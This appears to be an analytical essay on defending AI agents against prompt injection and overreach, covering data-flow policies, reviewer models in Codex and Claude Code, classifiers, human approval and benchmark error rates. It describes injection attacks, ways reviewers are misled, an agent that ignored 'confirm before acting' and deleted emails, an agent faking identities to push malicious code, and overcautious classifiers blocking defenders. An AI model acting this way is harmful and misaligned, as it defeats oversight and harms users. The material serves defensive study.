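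Such tests can miss combinations spread across several agents. One agent might summarise customer records in a shared folder, while another reads that folder and emails outside partners. Each could pass its own review. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a check for this at the design stage. It links two agents if one can write something the other reads, or if they can exchange messages, provided their combined reach exceeds a threshold the company has set. The company then examines each linked group for dangerous combinations, such as an agent that cannot read sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's access to it.

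Parisel treats every message channel as two-way, because a sub-agent's reply can influence the agent that gave it the job. The check is deliberately cautious and shows only that agents could combine their powers. Parisel illustrates it with an example company but has not tested it on a real one.

### When a useful task needs all three

Many of the jobs people most want to delegate need the forbidden combination. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers, consult the user's private correspondence and send replies. An accounts agent reads an invoice from outside, checks it against company records and pays it. A coding agent may need to fix a private program because a member of the public reported a bug. Garby and colleagues report that the developers of TypeGuard, another system that enforces data-flow policies, concluded that many benchmark tasks need flows that no secure policy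 would allow. TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 workplace-messaging tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

An agent can often still do most of its task when developers restrict one property. Meta suggests letting the email assistant write freely to trusted recipients while a person checks drafts to anyone else. The accounts agent could use a reader that has no tools and returns only an amount and an invoice number, which ordinary software compares with the purchase order. Such a reader works when the useful information fits a narrow format, but not when the agent has to understand and act on a page of free text.

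Another option is to write the exception into the plan. Garby and colleagues built an agent called RANDORI, whose planner can endorse a particular piece of untrusted data for use in a sensitive action. The planner must do this before the agent reads any real outside content, so hostile text cannot prompt an endorsement. With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with policies on. Across three models, it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. The researchers also proved that the label tracking in its underlying software is sound. When they removed endorsements, one model's completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5%.

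Developers who find the policies too restrictive may turn them off or, as with Wikipedia, label a doubtful source as trusted. Either choice is riskier than an endorsement because it applies to every task, and developers may forget to reverse it.

RANDORI's two failures came from the same task. The user asked the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The labels correctly marked the payment details as coming from an untrusted file, but the planner endorsed them because the task required it. Blocking the endorsement stopped the attack but also prevented the legitimate payment. The agent needs a person or another model to judge whether a bill is genuine so that it can pay real bills and refuse forged ones.

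## The case for trained models and automated reviewers

A fixed rule can cap a payment but cannot judge whether the user meant to pay that bill. OpenAI and Anthropic argue that a model often can, because it can compare a proposed action with the user's request. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude Code for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's reviewer model blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request. A fixed rule against that role would also have stopped administrators who needed it.

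The companies also argue that people abandon strict rules. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex users once had to choose between frequent approval prompts and a "Full Access" mode with no enforced limits. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, a rule that permits almost anything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users start 25% of interactive sessions with permission prompts bypassed. For these users, the realistic alternative to a fallible reviewer is often no check.

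In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong, recommends adding models that detect attacks because fixed controls alone may restrict useful work too much. It also warns against relying on detection alone.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

The first of these safeguards is inside the model that chooses the agent's next action. Developers train it to rank instructions by source, with system messages first, then developers, users and, last of all, tool outputs. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define this ranking mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the responses that the i-th source allows, counting down from the highest priority. Then:

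- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response satisfies both
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with everything ranked above it. Taken literally, this rule would let the agent follow a web page's instruction to email a stranger when the user asked only for a summary of the page, because nothing ranked higher forbids the email. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which the model should treat tool outputs as information and not follow new instructions in them.

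Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on simple exercises, such as keeping a PIN secret, while another model wrote messages designed to make it fail. A short program checked each answer. A model could score well on such exercises by refusing anything that mentioned a password, so the researchers added harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. The model's helpfulness score on safety-sensitive conversations was 77.3% after the full training and 61.3% after training without these requests.

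Across 16 tests, the training raised the model's average score from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal set of fixed prompt injections, the score rose from 44% to 100%. Training also helped the model refuse harmful requests from users. When the system message contained a safety policy, training reduced the model's rate of unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. That offers some protection against malicious users, but a convincing lie can make a harmful request appear to comply with the policy.

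McCauley and colleagues at the AI security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. On average, the models followed system instructions over conflicting user instructions 84.6% of the time, but followed user instructions over conflicting tool outputs only 69.6% of the time. The second figure matters more for prompt injection, and it ranged from 5.4% for an open Qwen model to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. Models were better at refusing to disclose information (80.3%) than at ignoring instructions to change the format or language of an answer (49.8%).

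Adding a detailed warning about prompt injection to the system message raised the average score on tool-output conflicts from 63.4% to 76.2%, but it made almost no difference to the Qwen model. Developers therefore need to test the model they plan to use, and cannot assume that a good prompt will make up for a weak model.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories, such as harmless and harmful. Providers can run one on each request before the main model answers and another on the answer. These classifiers run on the provider's servers, so attackers who control their own harness cannot simply remove them.

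Classifiers cost money to run and sometimes block harmless requests. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, an earlier system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Anthropic then tried a classifier that reads the request and answer together. It cut successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) by more than half but needed 50% more computing power.

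To reduce the overhead, Anthropic now screens every exchange with a lightweight classifier and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. According to a summary from the United Nations University, the first stage monitors the main model's internal activity and flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system has a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. At that rate, a million harmless requests would lead to about 500 refusals instead of 3,800.

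Claude Code's auto mode also screens files, web pages and other tool outputs before they enter the agent's prompt. If something looks like an injection, the screen adds a warning but leaves the content in place. Pages flagged by mistake therefore remain usable, but the agent can still follow a hostile instruction despite the warning.

### What reviewer models receive

A reviewer model acts at the third step of the agent loop, before the harness runs a tool call. The table is based on OpenAI's *Auto-review* and Anthropic's description of auto mode.

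| | Codex auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to review | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, MCP calls that need approval, and new websites in the browser | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new sub-agents and file changes outside the project |
| What the reviewer receives | User messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and outputs, and the proposed action | User messages and tool calls |
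| What the harness withholds | The agent's hidden reasoning | The agent's own messages and all tool outputs |
| What follows a refusal | The agent gets the reason and must find a safer way or ask the user | The agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way |
| When refusals stop the agent | After 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, when a person takes over or, if nobody is present, the process ends |

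Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the reviewer because the agent might talk it into a bad decision, for instance by insisting that the user had already agreed. It also withholds tool outputs because they may contain hostile instructions. The reviewer can often judge an action without them. For example, sending passwords to an outside address is wrong whatever the agent has just read. But the reviewer cannot check some details. If the agent wants to cancel a job the user never named, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

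In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer became worse at catching overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and tool outputs. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

OpenAI gives its reviewer more evidence and lets it run its own read-only checks. This should help the reviewer establish facts, but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

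Both companies try to limit how much a refusal disrupts the work. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. A Codex user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may refuse it again. Auto mode now has a category of actions that its reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. To take such an action, the user must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

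Auto mode also reviews the handover when an agent delegates work, because the sub-agent's reviewer would otherwise treat the main agent's instruction as the user's. When the sub-agent finishes, a second review covers everything it did. If that review finds a problem, the main agent receives a warning along with the results.

Neither reviewer checks every action. If a hostile file led the parser-bug agent to disable a security test, the change would be an ordinary edit inside the project, which neither product sends for review by default. The repository's rules or the person who reads the draft would have to catch it.

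### How often reviewers are wrong

The companies have published several error rates for their reviewers. "Missed" is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer allowed, and "false alarms" is the share of acceptable actions that it blocked.

| Reviewer | Test set and source | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic staff | Not measured | 0.4% |
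| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions from staff sessions | 17% | Not measured |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands from a study with paid testers | 11% | Not measured |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, number unpublished | 7% | Not published |
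| Codex auto-review, April 2026 | Real requests that OpenAI staff had approved, number unpublished | Not measured | 0.9% |
| Codex auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions, number unpublished | 9.7% | Not published |
| Codex auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections, number unpublished | 0.7% | Not published |
| Codex auto-review, April 2026 | Hard cases from MonitoringBench, number unpublished | 3.9% | Not published |

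The 52 overeager actions are the closest to real use, but the sample is small. The reviewer missed about 9 of them (17%), so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a shared branch's history. Anthropic has not found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

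Auto mode could catch more overeager actions if it interrupted ordinary work more often. It first applies a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The slower review removes most of these false alarms but lets more overeager actions through.

OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate for prompt injection covers attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

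Harder cases can produce much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test with 128 scenarios that varied how much an action would affect and how risky its setting was. Auto mode missed 81.0% of actions that exceeded the user's authority (115 of 142) and blocked 19.8% of acceptable ones. Some misses were project edits that never reached the reviewer, but the miss rate was still 70.3% for the kinds of action that do. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer, but the gap between 17% and 81% is still a good reason for companies to test a reviewer on their own work.

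Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, helped Anthropic strengthen auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic made changes, Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Auto mode's reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

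Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no reviewer, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The OpenAI results are better evidence of the value of review. Without auto-review, 19.03% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so the reviewer prevented roughly 70% of successful attacks. OpenAI has since updated auto-review, and the attacks did not adapt to either company's reviewer.

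A reviewer's refusals can be false alarms as well as blocked harmful actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer where roughly 10% of sessions included a refusal, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is effective. It may be, but false alarms on 0.4% of tool calls would produce the same figure if each session had about 26 calls.

### Restricted access to cyber capabilities

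A reviewer that relies on the user's messages offers little protection against a user who lies. For security work, Anthropic therefore combines classifiers with checks on who the user is.

Some activities, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, have almost no honest purpose. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* explains that the company blocks these by default and that users cannot lift the block through a self-service application. For activities that have legitimate uses, security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic says the programme has offered three levels of access since 6 October 2026, starting with Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Applicants must identify themselves and their organisation, describe their work and attest to certain security controls. Anthropic limits independent researchers to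 the "Defense" level.

GTG-1002 and the attacker who breached 14 companies only had to tell the model that they were authorised testers. Verification instead requires evidence from outside the conversation. It would not stop someone who took over a verified user's account, so the applicant's security matters too.

Anthropic can also pass a suspicious request to a weaker model. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Fable 5's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude then either refuses or answers with Opus 4.8, so an honest user may still get a useful answer. But the protection depends on what the weaker model can't or won't do, and the attacker who breached 14 companies used the older Opus 4.5 for most of the operation.

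Anthropic designed these classifiers to block some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Business Insider found that even basic questions about cancer could make Claude switch to the weaker model.

Honest security workers also lose time. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked over a routine question and getting approval for "dual-use" work a few days after applying. AppSec Santa (2026) recounts how Claude Code refused to help a defender analyse a worm that targets Claude Code. Two anecdotes don't show how common this is, but waiting days would be a serious problem for someone responding to a live attack.

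### Do reviewers share the agent's blind spots?

A reviewer built from the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes. Codex's reviewer is a Codex agent. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) explains that OpenAI's separate system for reviewing code also uses the same model that writes the code. An attack that exploits a weakness in the model might therefore work on both the agent and the reviewer.

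OpenAI replies that the two copies have different jobs. It optimises the main agent to finish tasks, which can lead the agent to treat a blocked action as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewer only decides whether an action should run. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, people paid to attack the newly trained GPT-5-Mini succeeded on 11.7% of 265 tasks, and on 7.1% of 268 tasks when a second copy of the model checked its answers. The second copy received the whole conversation, so it had a different job but no independent information. It seems to have caught some of the first copy's mistakes but missed most of them, although the samples are small enough that chance could explain the difference.

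Changing what information the reviewer receives may help more. Anthropic's reviewer improved when it stopped receiving the agent's explanations and tool outputs. Trębacz found that code reviewers did much better when they could consult the whole repository instead of only the changed lines. After Apollo's first tests, Anthropic strengthened auto mode mainly by giving the reviewer more facts about its environment, such as whether a repository is public. The harness can check such facts itself instead of relying on the agent or a web page. It therefore seems most promising to give the reviewer facts that software has verified and to withhold text that an attacker could have written.

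This doesn't help when the agent and the reviewer both rely on the user's words, which may be ambiguous or false. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that auto-review does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could write a harmless-looking request or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

### Advisory and enforced checks

OpenAI distinguishes enforced controls, such as a policy that blocks payments above a threshold, from advisory checks, such as a review model that flags something ambiguous and recommends escalation. Codex auto-review and Claude Code's auto mode have features of both. The harness will not run a call they reject, but they are not guaranteed to reject the right calls. It helps to ask separately whether the agent can ignore a safeguard and whether the safeguard can misjudge an action.

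| Safeguard | Can the agent ignore it? | Can it misjudge? |
|---|---|---|
| Training to rank instructions | Yes, because nothing outside the model enforces it | Yes |
| Auto mode's warning about a suspicious file | Yes | Yes |
| A classifier that blocks an answer | No | Yes |
| A reviewer that refuses a tool call | No, though the agent may try another route | Yes |
| A payment system's spending limit | No | Not about the amount, but it cannot judge the purpose |

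OpenAI advises companies to place enforced controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, so a spending limit belongs in the payment system. A reviewer can then judge the payments that fall under the limit, such as the subscription renewal that OpenAI's invoice agent was never asked to make. Suppose the limit is $500 per payment and the agent attempts ten unauthorised payments. A reviewer that misses one in ten would let through about one of them, for no more than $500. Without the limit, that payment could be as large as the account balance.

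## The case for human approval and low-risk use

A company can absorb an occasional mistaken $500 payment, but it may never recover from losing its customer records. National cyber security agencies want a person to approve any action that could cause that much damage. They also advise organisations not to use agents for most work that could involve such actions, at least until there is a reliable way to secure agents.

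In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from five countries advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies are the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's web edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last changed on 10 September, keeps the same limit.

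The agencies mainly argue that nobody can yet predict how agents will fail. Flaws in an agent's permissions, behaviour and connections to other systems can combine in unexpected ways, and the methods for testing agents are immature. Until those methods improve, the agencies want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

An agent can have risky access even when its task looks low-risk, as with Cline's bug-sorting workflow and its publishing credential. An organisation that follows this advice therefore has to assess what the agent can reach as well as what it is supposed to do.

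### What the agencies ask for

The joint guidance has separate sections for agent developers and deployers. Developers should build in ways for people to monitor an agent, interrupt it, approve its decisions and reverse its actions. They should also ensure that an agent approved for low-risk work cannot move on to riskier work by itself. For high-stakes actions, the agencies suggest requiring that several agents agree and a person approves.

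Vendors and operators have to decide where most of these controls apply. The agencies ask them to classify actions by likely impact and reversibility, and to require approval for actions where a mistake would be damaging, such as system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They should also assign responsibility for errors in advance. The guidance contains no threshold for "low-risk", so each organisation has to set its own. The agencies insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs approval.

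In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent write access to every file on its devices to install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which would have stopped the deletion without delaying the patch.

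The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems had acted without authorisation. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace it. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the advice is mainly for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents. In the advice, the NCSC acknowledges that some agents will make decisions in live systems with little or no human intervention.

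The NCSC asks the designers of these environments to document what the agent may do, which "red lines" it must not cross and when it should stop and ask for approval. On long tasks, designers may need to repeat critical instructions, because the agent can lose them when the harness shortens its prompt. The NCSC also warns designers to back up prompts with technical controls.

The NCSC's guidance leaves deployers to decide how much autonomy the job needs and how much risk they will accept. They must also decide whether people approve actions beforehand, monitor the agent and intervene, or stay out of the process. For higher-risk uses, the guidance recommends keeping human oversight and naming the people responsible for the agent. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* quotes a simpler test from the agency: an agent is not ready if the organisation cannot understand,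 monitor or contain what it does.

Both documents let organisations extend an agent's autonomy over time. The joint guidance recommends phased deployment, with autonomy reduced after failures, and the NCSC suggests running trials in office hours before letting agents work at night or at weekends. Extending autonomy gradually is sensible, but it depends on evidence that may be hard to get. The joint guidance warns that gaps in current evaluations make reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible". Months of trouble-free work show that an agent handles ordinary tasks well but provide much less evidence of how it would respond to an attacker.

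### How an approval step should work

The harness has to enforce the approval step, because an agent can ignore an instruction to ask first. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

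*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design in which software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. Developers sort actions into these groups by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. For the parser-bug agent, the harness might allow edits to the parser, forbid deleting the repository, and ask a person before the agent adds a new package.

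*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a system for running scientific computing jobs. By default, its agents can edit files in the user's project and data folders without asking. They always need approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, because they could otherwise change their own permission settings. They also need approval to submit a job, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

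The approval prompt should show the action's effect, the resource it involves and where any data will go. Many prompts show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Sometimes a reviewer can't judge an action even with its full details. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and ask for approval to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so to spot the problem the reviewer has to know what went into the file and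 what the user originally asked for.

Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt that provides this information. It quotes the user's restriction word for word, lists the exact tool, file and recipient, and states that the combined effect would be to send the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows. The reviewer can open the records behind that statement, and the prompt marks any gaps in those records.

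An approval should cover only the exact action the user reviewed. If the agent changes report.csv after the user approves it, the harness should request approval again. The joint guidance warns about systems that check authority only at startup, since an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision long after the circumstances have changed. Approval for a whole session has the same weakness. Some products also let the user edit the action before approving it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). In the invoice example, the user could replace the attachment with the totals instead of rejecting the whole request.

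The agent must not write the only description of its own request, because an attacker who has steered the agent would then control what the reviewer reads. In Hossain and colleagues' system, trusted software records the agent's actual calls and never relies on the agent's account of them.

People are poor at noticing when an agent misleads them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people carry out realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed a problem, and only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Technical experts often did worse, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. Like most people who approve an agent's requests at work, the participants were trying to finish a task and had no reason to suspect an attack.

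Descriptions written by software can also be wrong. In a test by Hossain and colleagues, their monitor detected 89.2% of 120 harmful requests. A reviewer who trusts its summaries completely could approve most of the requests it missed, so reviewers need the link to the underlying records.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, which *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites as a sign of fatigue. The figure is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, since most requests from an agent working as intended should be approved. More worryingly, 33.6% of the software practitioners in the study's survey said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and the true share is probably higher because people tend not to admit this. However, 22.4% refuse to give blanket permission and prefer to decide each time.

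*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole. That could be reasonable when the agent's mistakes can be undone, but an interruption comes too late once the agent has sent a file or made a payment.

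Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the action would do. These reports cannot show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because people rarely report sessions that went well.

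Two controlled studies tested whether people catch harmful actions when they do review them. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action individually. Yan's figures imply that this group blocked only about 60% of the actions that overreached, compared with about 54% for an automated reviewer.

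Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the person saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
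| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, although people using the consequence view also decided faster and understood the requests slightly better. Neither the log nor the consequence view was reliable when the harm depended on several linked steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. Better prompts also made people a little more likely to refuse legitimate work.

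These results probably overstate how well people would catch harmful requests in everyday use. The volunteers made only 12 decisions and half the requests were harmful, so they had much more reason to stay alert than someone who has approved 150 harmless requests in a row.

### Fewer and better-placed approvals

Supporters of human approval respond that companies should ask people for approval less often and give them more information when they do. Suppose an accounts agent makes 200 tool calls while reconciling a month of invoices. In 197 of them, it reads invoices, looks up purchase orders and updates a working spreadsheet. In the other three, which are consequential, it pays a supplier, deletes duplicate records and sends a file to the auditor. The file contains the forbidden invoice rows, and everything else is legitimate.

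The table compares two ways of supervising this run, using the times and error rates from Hossain and colleagues' study.

| | Short prompt on all 200 calls | Consequence view on three calls |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing | 200 × 16.3 seconds, or about 54 minutes | 3 × 33.2 seconds, or about 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Chance that the person approves the harmful file | 55.0% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate calls wrongly refused | 199 × 8.3%, or about 17 | 2 × 14.2%, or about 0.3 |

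Asking less often saves time, and the better prompt makes people more likely to catch the harmful file. A company could use the consequence view for all 200 calls, but reviewing them would take about 1 hour 51 minutes, and few people would keep reading carefully for that long. Careful review is practical when people are asked only three times. The estimate of 17 wrongly refused calls is probably too high, because people would approve most routine reads without hesitation, but that habit would also make them more likely to approve the harmful file.

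Yan's study shows that reducing the number of prompts is not enough. Another group in the study chose in advance whether to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. These rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who judged every action. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so people still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 133 of the 148 unauthorised actions that went ahead. The rules would have helped more if people had used them to forbid actions outright.

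Software can also decide clear cases without involving a person. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block requests automatically, one agent did something unauthorised in 6 of 120 attack runs, down from 52, and completed 100 legitimate runs, down from 104. They suggest sending requests the monitor cannot classify to a person, with a note of what information is missing. Similarly, the NCSC's network advice is to allow access to approved destinations automatically and require manual approval for traffic outside agreed boundaries. This seems more practical than the joint guidance's suggestion of human checkpoints for outbound traffic, which could produce a prompt every time an agent opened a web page.

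A well-placed human reviewer can stop an attack that has got past every other safeguard. During cyber tests by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, an agent with internet access tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who noticed the malicious code and refused to approve it. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, AISI's report identified human review and good security practice as critical to limiting the damage. The maintainer was better placed than a typical user approving prompts, being responsible for the project and able to read the proposed code instead of relying on the agent's description. Restricting the agent's internet access would probably have prevented the attempt, though AISI had deliberately allowed it.

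Asking a human to approve three of the 200 calls works only if the developer has identified the right three. If the rules classify sending a file to an approved auditor as routine, nobody will review it. The other 197 calls run without approval, so narrow permissions and a sandbox have to keep them harmless. Approval also doesn't help when the attacker is the one giving it, as in the GTG-1002 campaign.

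## Can a model's own judgement be relied on?

The safety of the accounts agent's 197 unapproved calls also depends on the model ignoring hostile instructions in an invoice and keeping to the user's task. Specialists disagree about how far to trust it to do so. Some point to rapidly improving test results, while others think those results matter little as long as attackers can keep trying. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in August 2025, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

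### Results against known attacks

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, holds public competitions where people try to write prompt injections that work on leading models. It has turned the entries into a benchmark with AISI, AISI's US counterpart and several developers. Gray Swan kept 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models and used them in 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. An attack succeeds if it gets the agent to do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment.

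Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that a single attempt against the model succeeded 0.1% of the time, and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The success rate with 15 attempts was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5, 6.5% for the older Fable 5 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. For most of the other models, it was between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's failures were mostly in tasks that involved operating a screen.

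Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, so the comparison probably doesn't make them look more secure than they are. However, Anthropic left out models that competitors had recently targeted, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. The benchmark therefore measures how well old attacks work on new models, and an attacker who prepared for Fable 5.1 might do better.

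TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. Instructions hidden in content the agent reads succeeded more often, in 3.77% of attempts against Sol and 2.94% against the related model Luna. These rates come from test environments and do not give the probability of a real breach. They also can't be compared with Gray Swan's, because the attacks and tasks were different. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have newer models now.

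### One attempt and many

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table shows how quickly this probability rises with n, even when p is low.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (Fable 5.1 operating a screen, in a separate test) | 0.7% | 7% | 50% |
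| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's test of hidden instructions) | 32% | 98% | Almost 100% |

An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without targeting any particular user. At a success rate of 0.07%, an email sent to 100,000 inboxes would fool about 70 agents. Each user would receive only one hostile message, so limiting repeated attempts against one user would not help.

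The formula overstates the risk to a typical deployment, because an agent may resist every attack in one situation and fall for many in another. In a February 2026 test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would almost certainly include a success, but the measured rate of at least one success was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Evidently, no attack worked in some scenarios. This is reassuring for a company whose agent works in a resistant situation, but few companies know whether theirs does, and an attacker with many possible targets only needs to find the weak ones.

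### Attackers that learn

Adaptive attackers have got past many published defences that did well in fixed tests, so Anthropic also uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through practice. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gives it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models.

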